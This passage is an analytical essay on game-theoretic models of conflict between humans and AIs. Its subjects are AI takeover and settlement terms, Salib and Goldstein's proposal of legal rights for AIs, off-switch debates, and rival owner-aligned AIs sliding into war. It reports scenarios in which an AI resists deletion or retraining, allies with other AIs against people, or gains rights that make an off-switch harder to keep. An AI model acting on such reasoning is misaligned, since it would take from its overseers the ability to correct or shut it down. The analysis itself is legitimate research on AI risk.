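The AIs may not trust each other to share what they seize. Suppose A and B might fight over the 80 units after defeating people, and this second war would destroy another 20, leaving each with 30 on average. Attacking people would still be better for them than an equal split unless the chance of a second war was above two thirds. Distrust therefore protects people only if it is severe, and AIs that could make binding promises would have little reason to distrust each other. The ability to make such promises would help A and B avoid a war, but it could also make it easier for them to ally against people.

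### What a stronger AI would offer

An AI, or several acting together, that could defeat people at little risk might still settle to avoid the damage of a war, and some supporters of faster AI development expect that it would. But in a settlement, people could not get more than the AI would lose by fighting. If the AI was certain to win a war over 100 units and would lose 3 by fighting, it would leave people at most 3. People who expected to lose everything in a war would accept even less.

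Critics doubt that this would be enough to live on. Housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh would take roughly 5% of the world's land, but farming already uses about a third. A settlement could prevent human extinction and still leave most people much poorer than they are now.

A tiny share of the resources that an AI might eventually control in space could support everyone comfortably. But people need resources from the start, when the AI has relatively few and can gain most by investing them in growth. The AI would rather share resources later, when it would be strong enough to refuse. People would therefore face the same commitment problem that can lead to preventive war.

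People could get better terms if they could make a war more damaging to the AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This might harm an AI much more than it would harm people. But the system would strengthen people's position only if the AI could not disable it first. A false alarm could also do serious damage.

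### Contracts and property for AIs

The law professor Salib and Goldstein, whose theory of war between people and AI appears earlier, mainly want to make peace more valuable. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Their argument concerns AIs strong enough to threaten people but too weak to win a war without risk.

Under existing law, developers own their AIs and can delete or retrain them. An AI with goals of its own has reason to expect this and resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game between humanity and a single AI, in which an attack by people includes shutting down or retraining the AI. They chose these numbers for illustration:

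| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People get 5,000, AI gets 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People get 0, AI gets 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects to lose everything.

Protecting the AI from deletion might help, but only with some payoffs. Suppose people must keep the AI running but can make it work for them. The AI will work rather than attack only if it gets more than 1,000 points. People will prefer putting the AI to work to leaving it alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if there are 5,000 points to divide, but not if there are 3,999. The AI may also doubt that people will keep honouring a protection that gains them so little.

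A contract between people and an AI not to fight would be useless, since the courts might not survive a fight to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each trade is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 points it could get from a one-sided attack.

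Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But with heavy enough discounting, no number of trades is sufficient. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading will end for good, all future trade is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points. Trade is worth more than an attack only if that chance is below 0.06%. A chance that low may be more plausible if trades are very frequent, and Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of them.

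Trade between people and AIs could end if people no longer had anything worth selling. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone less skilled can make sense if your own time has a better use. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do their own taxes in half an hour saves $200 by paying an accountant $300. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy might prefer to seize the power supply, because people need energy to live.

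Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it is sure that the other will. If future trade is worth 6,000 points to each side, an AI does better to trade only if it thinks the chance that people will attack is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000 points, the AI can accept a risk of up to 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting these rights early, while people could still exploit AIs safely. Giving up the gains from exploiting AIs would be a credible sign that people intended to cooperate.

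An AI could also use its earnings to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, which courts could enforce with fines once the AI had property to lose. They argue that the rights probably wouldn't make war more likely, because their model already predicts war without the rights, though a delayed war could be deadlier. This argument depends on the prisoner's dilemma being the right model. If people and the AI would otherwise have left each other alone, rights that made the AI more powerful could create a new danger.

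Most evidence that trade promotes peace comes from people and states. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but none involves a party whose abilities are growing as quickly as an AI's might.

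Some experts worry that AI rights would outlaw an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process could balance an AI's rights against human safety, as it does when human rights conflict. This would work best for an AI that still obeyed the courts. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that AIs have an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers that define a neural network) and the computing power they need. Such a right would be harder to reconcile with an off-switch.

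*Against Coercion* also points out that a shared legal order would protect AIs from one another. Salib and Goldstein's model has only one AI, so it does not cover that protection. In the three-way illustration, an AI that feared becoming the next victim would have a reason to defend a law that protected everyone. But AIs could also keep the law among themselves and exclude people. Dai argued that AIs that could merge might not need such laws.

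*Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes self-ownership and contract rights for AIs that ask for autonomy, while admitting that this looks risky. Supporters of such proposals point out that guarantees of religious liberty helped people with conflicting values live together after Europe's wars of religion. They add that institutions often keep corporations and states from doing serious harm, even though both pursue their own interests. Critics reply that corporations are still run by people, who need breathable air. They argue that AIs that did not care about people could all gain by agreeing to take people's property, and would have no reason to limit pollution for people's sake.

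### Faithful AIs with rival owners

AIs can come into conflict even if each does what its owner wants. If two rival groups of people each built an AI that faithfully served the group's interests, the AIs would be rivals too. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think that such AIs could start wars that every owner would have rejected on reflection when they deployed the AIs.

According to one argument, two things must go wrong for war to break out between AI agents. An AI must lack some ability it needs to cooperate or misunderstand its owner's preferences about conflict, and consulting the owner must fail to prevent the war.

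In the earlier game, A and B each choose whether to insist on 60 of 100 units. A insisted when it valued a war at 30 points and saw a 30% chance that B would insist too. But A's owner might value a war at −100 points, because people would die in it. At the same 30% chance, insisting would then be worth only 12 points to the owner, compared with 47 for being flexible. The owner would want A to insist only if the chance that B would insist was below about 7%.

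A might also know how bad its owner thinks a war would be but misjudge how the owner would want it to bargain. For instance, it might use the wrong idea of fairness or commit itself after too little thought.

Asking the owner should catch many of these mistakes, but A may have to act before the owner can reply. A may also have made a binding commitment before it realised there was anything to ask. Or AI advice may distort the owner's decision, leading them to approve a war they would have rejected when they deployed A.

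*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* similarly warns that AIs could act too quickly for human institutions to resolve their owners' disputes. It concludes that people must settle such disputes themselves through democratic procedures, because no AI would have the support of all the owners. These procedures would be too slow during a crisis, so the owners would need to agree on rules beforehand. For example, they could choose a mediator that follows a known rule, or instruct their AIs to treat a clash of demands as harmless.

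Clifton and colleagues suggest several ways to train AIs that would make such wars less likely. For example, developers could avoid rewarding AIs for doing better than their rivals, since this can make them spiteful. Developers can foresee this danger without knowing exactly what goals the AIs will develop. Similarly, an observer of human evolution might not have predicted what people would value, but could have predicted that they would sometimes want to harm or help one another.

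Developers could also reward helpful behaviour and punish harmful behaviour early in training, while an AI's goals are still forming. Clifton and colleagues think simple measures like these could make conflict less severe even if developers fail to align the AI in other ways. They think it would be harder to teach a misaligned AI to bargain well, and that skill could also help the AI join a coalition against people.

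For AIs that do serve their owners, Clifton and colleagues propose a manual to help owners train them to avoid failures of cooperation. It might include instructions for AIs not to think about some subjects, such as distant superintelligences, if thinking about them could lead the AIs into harmful commitments. They also recommend measuring how existing language models behave in conflicts and improving the feedback people give these models.

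Much of this research could wait until faithful AIs can do it faster than people. Clifton and colleagues accept this and would give lower priority to questions that can wait. But people would still need to know how to use those AIs without letting them make bad commitments first, and some AIs might become irreversibly misaligned before they could help.
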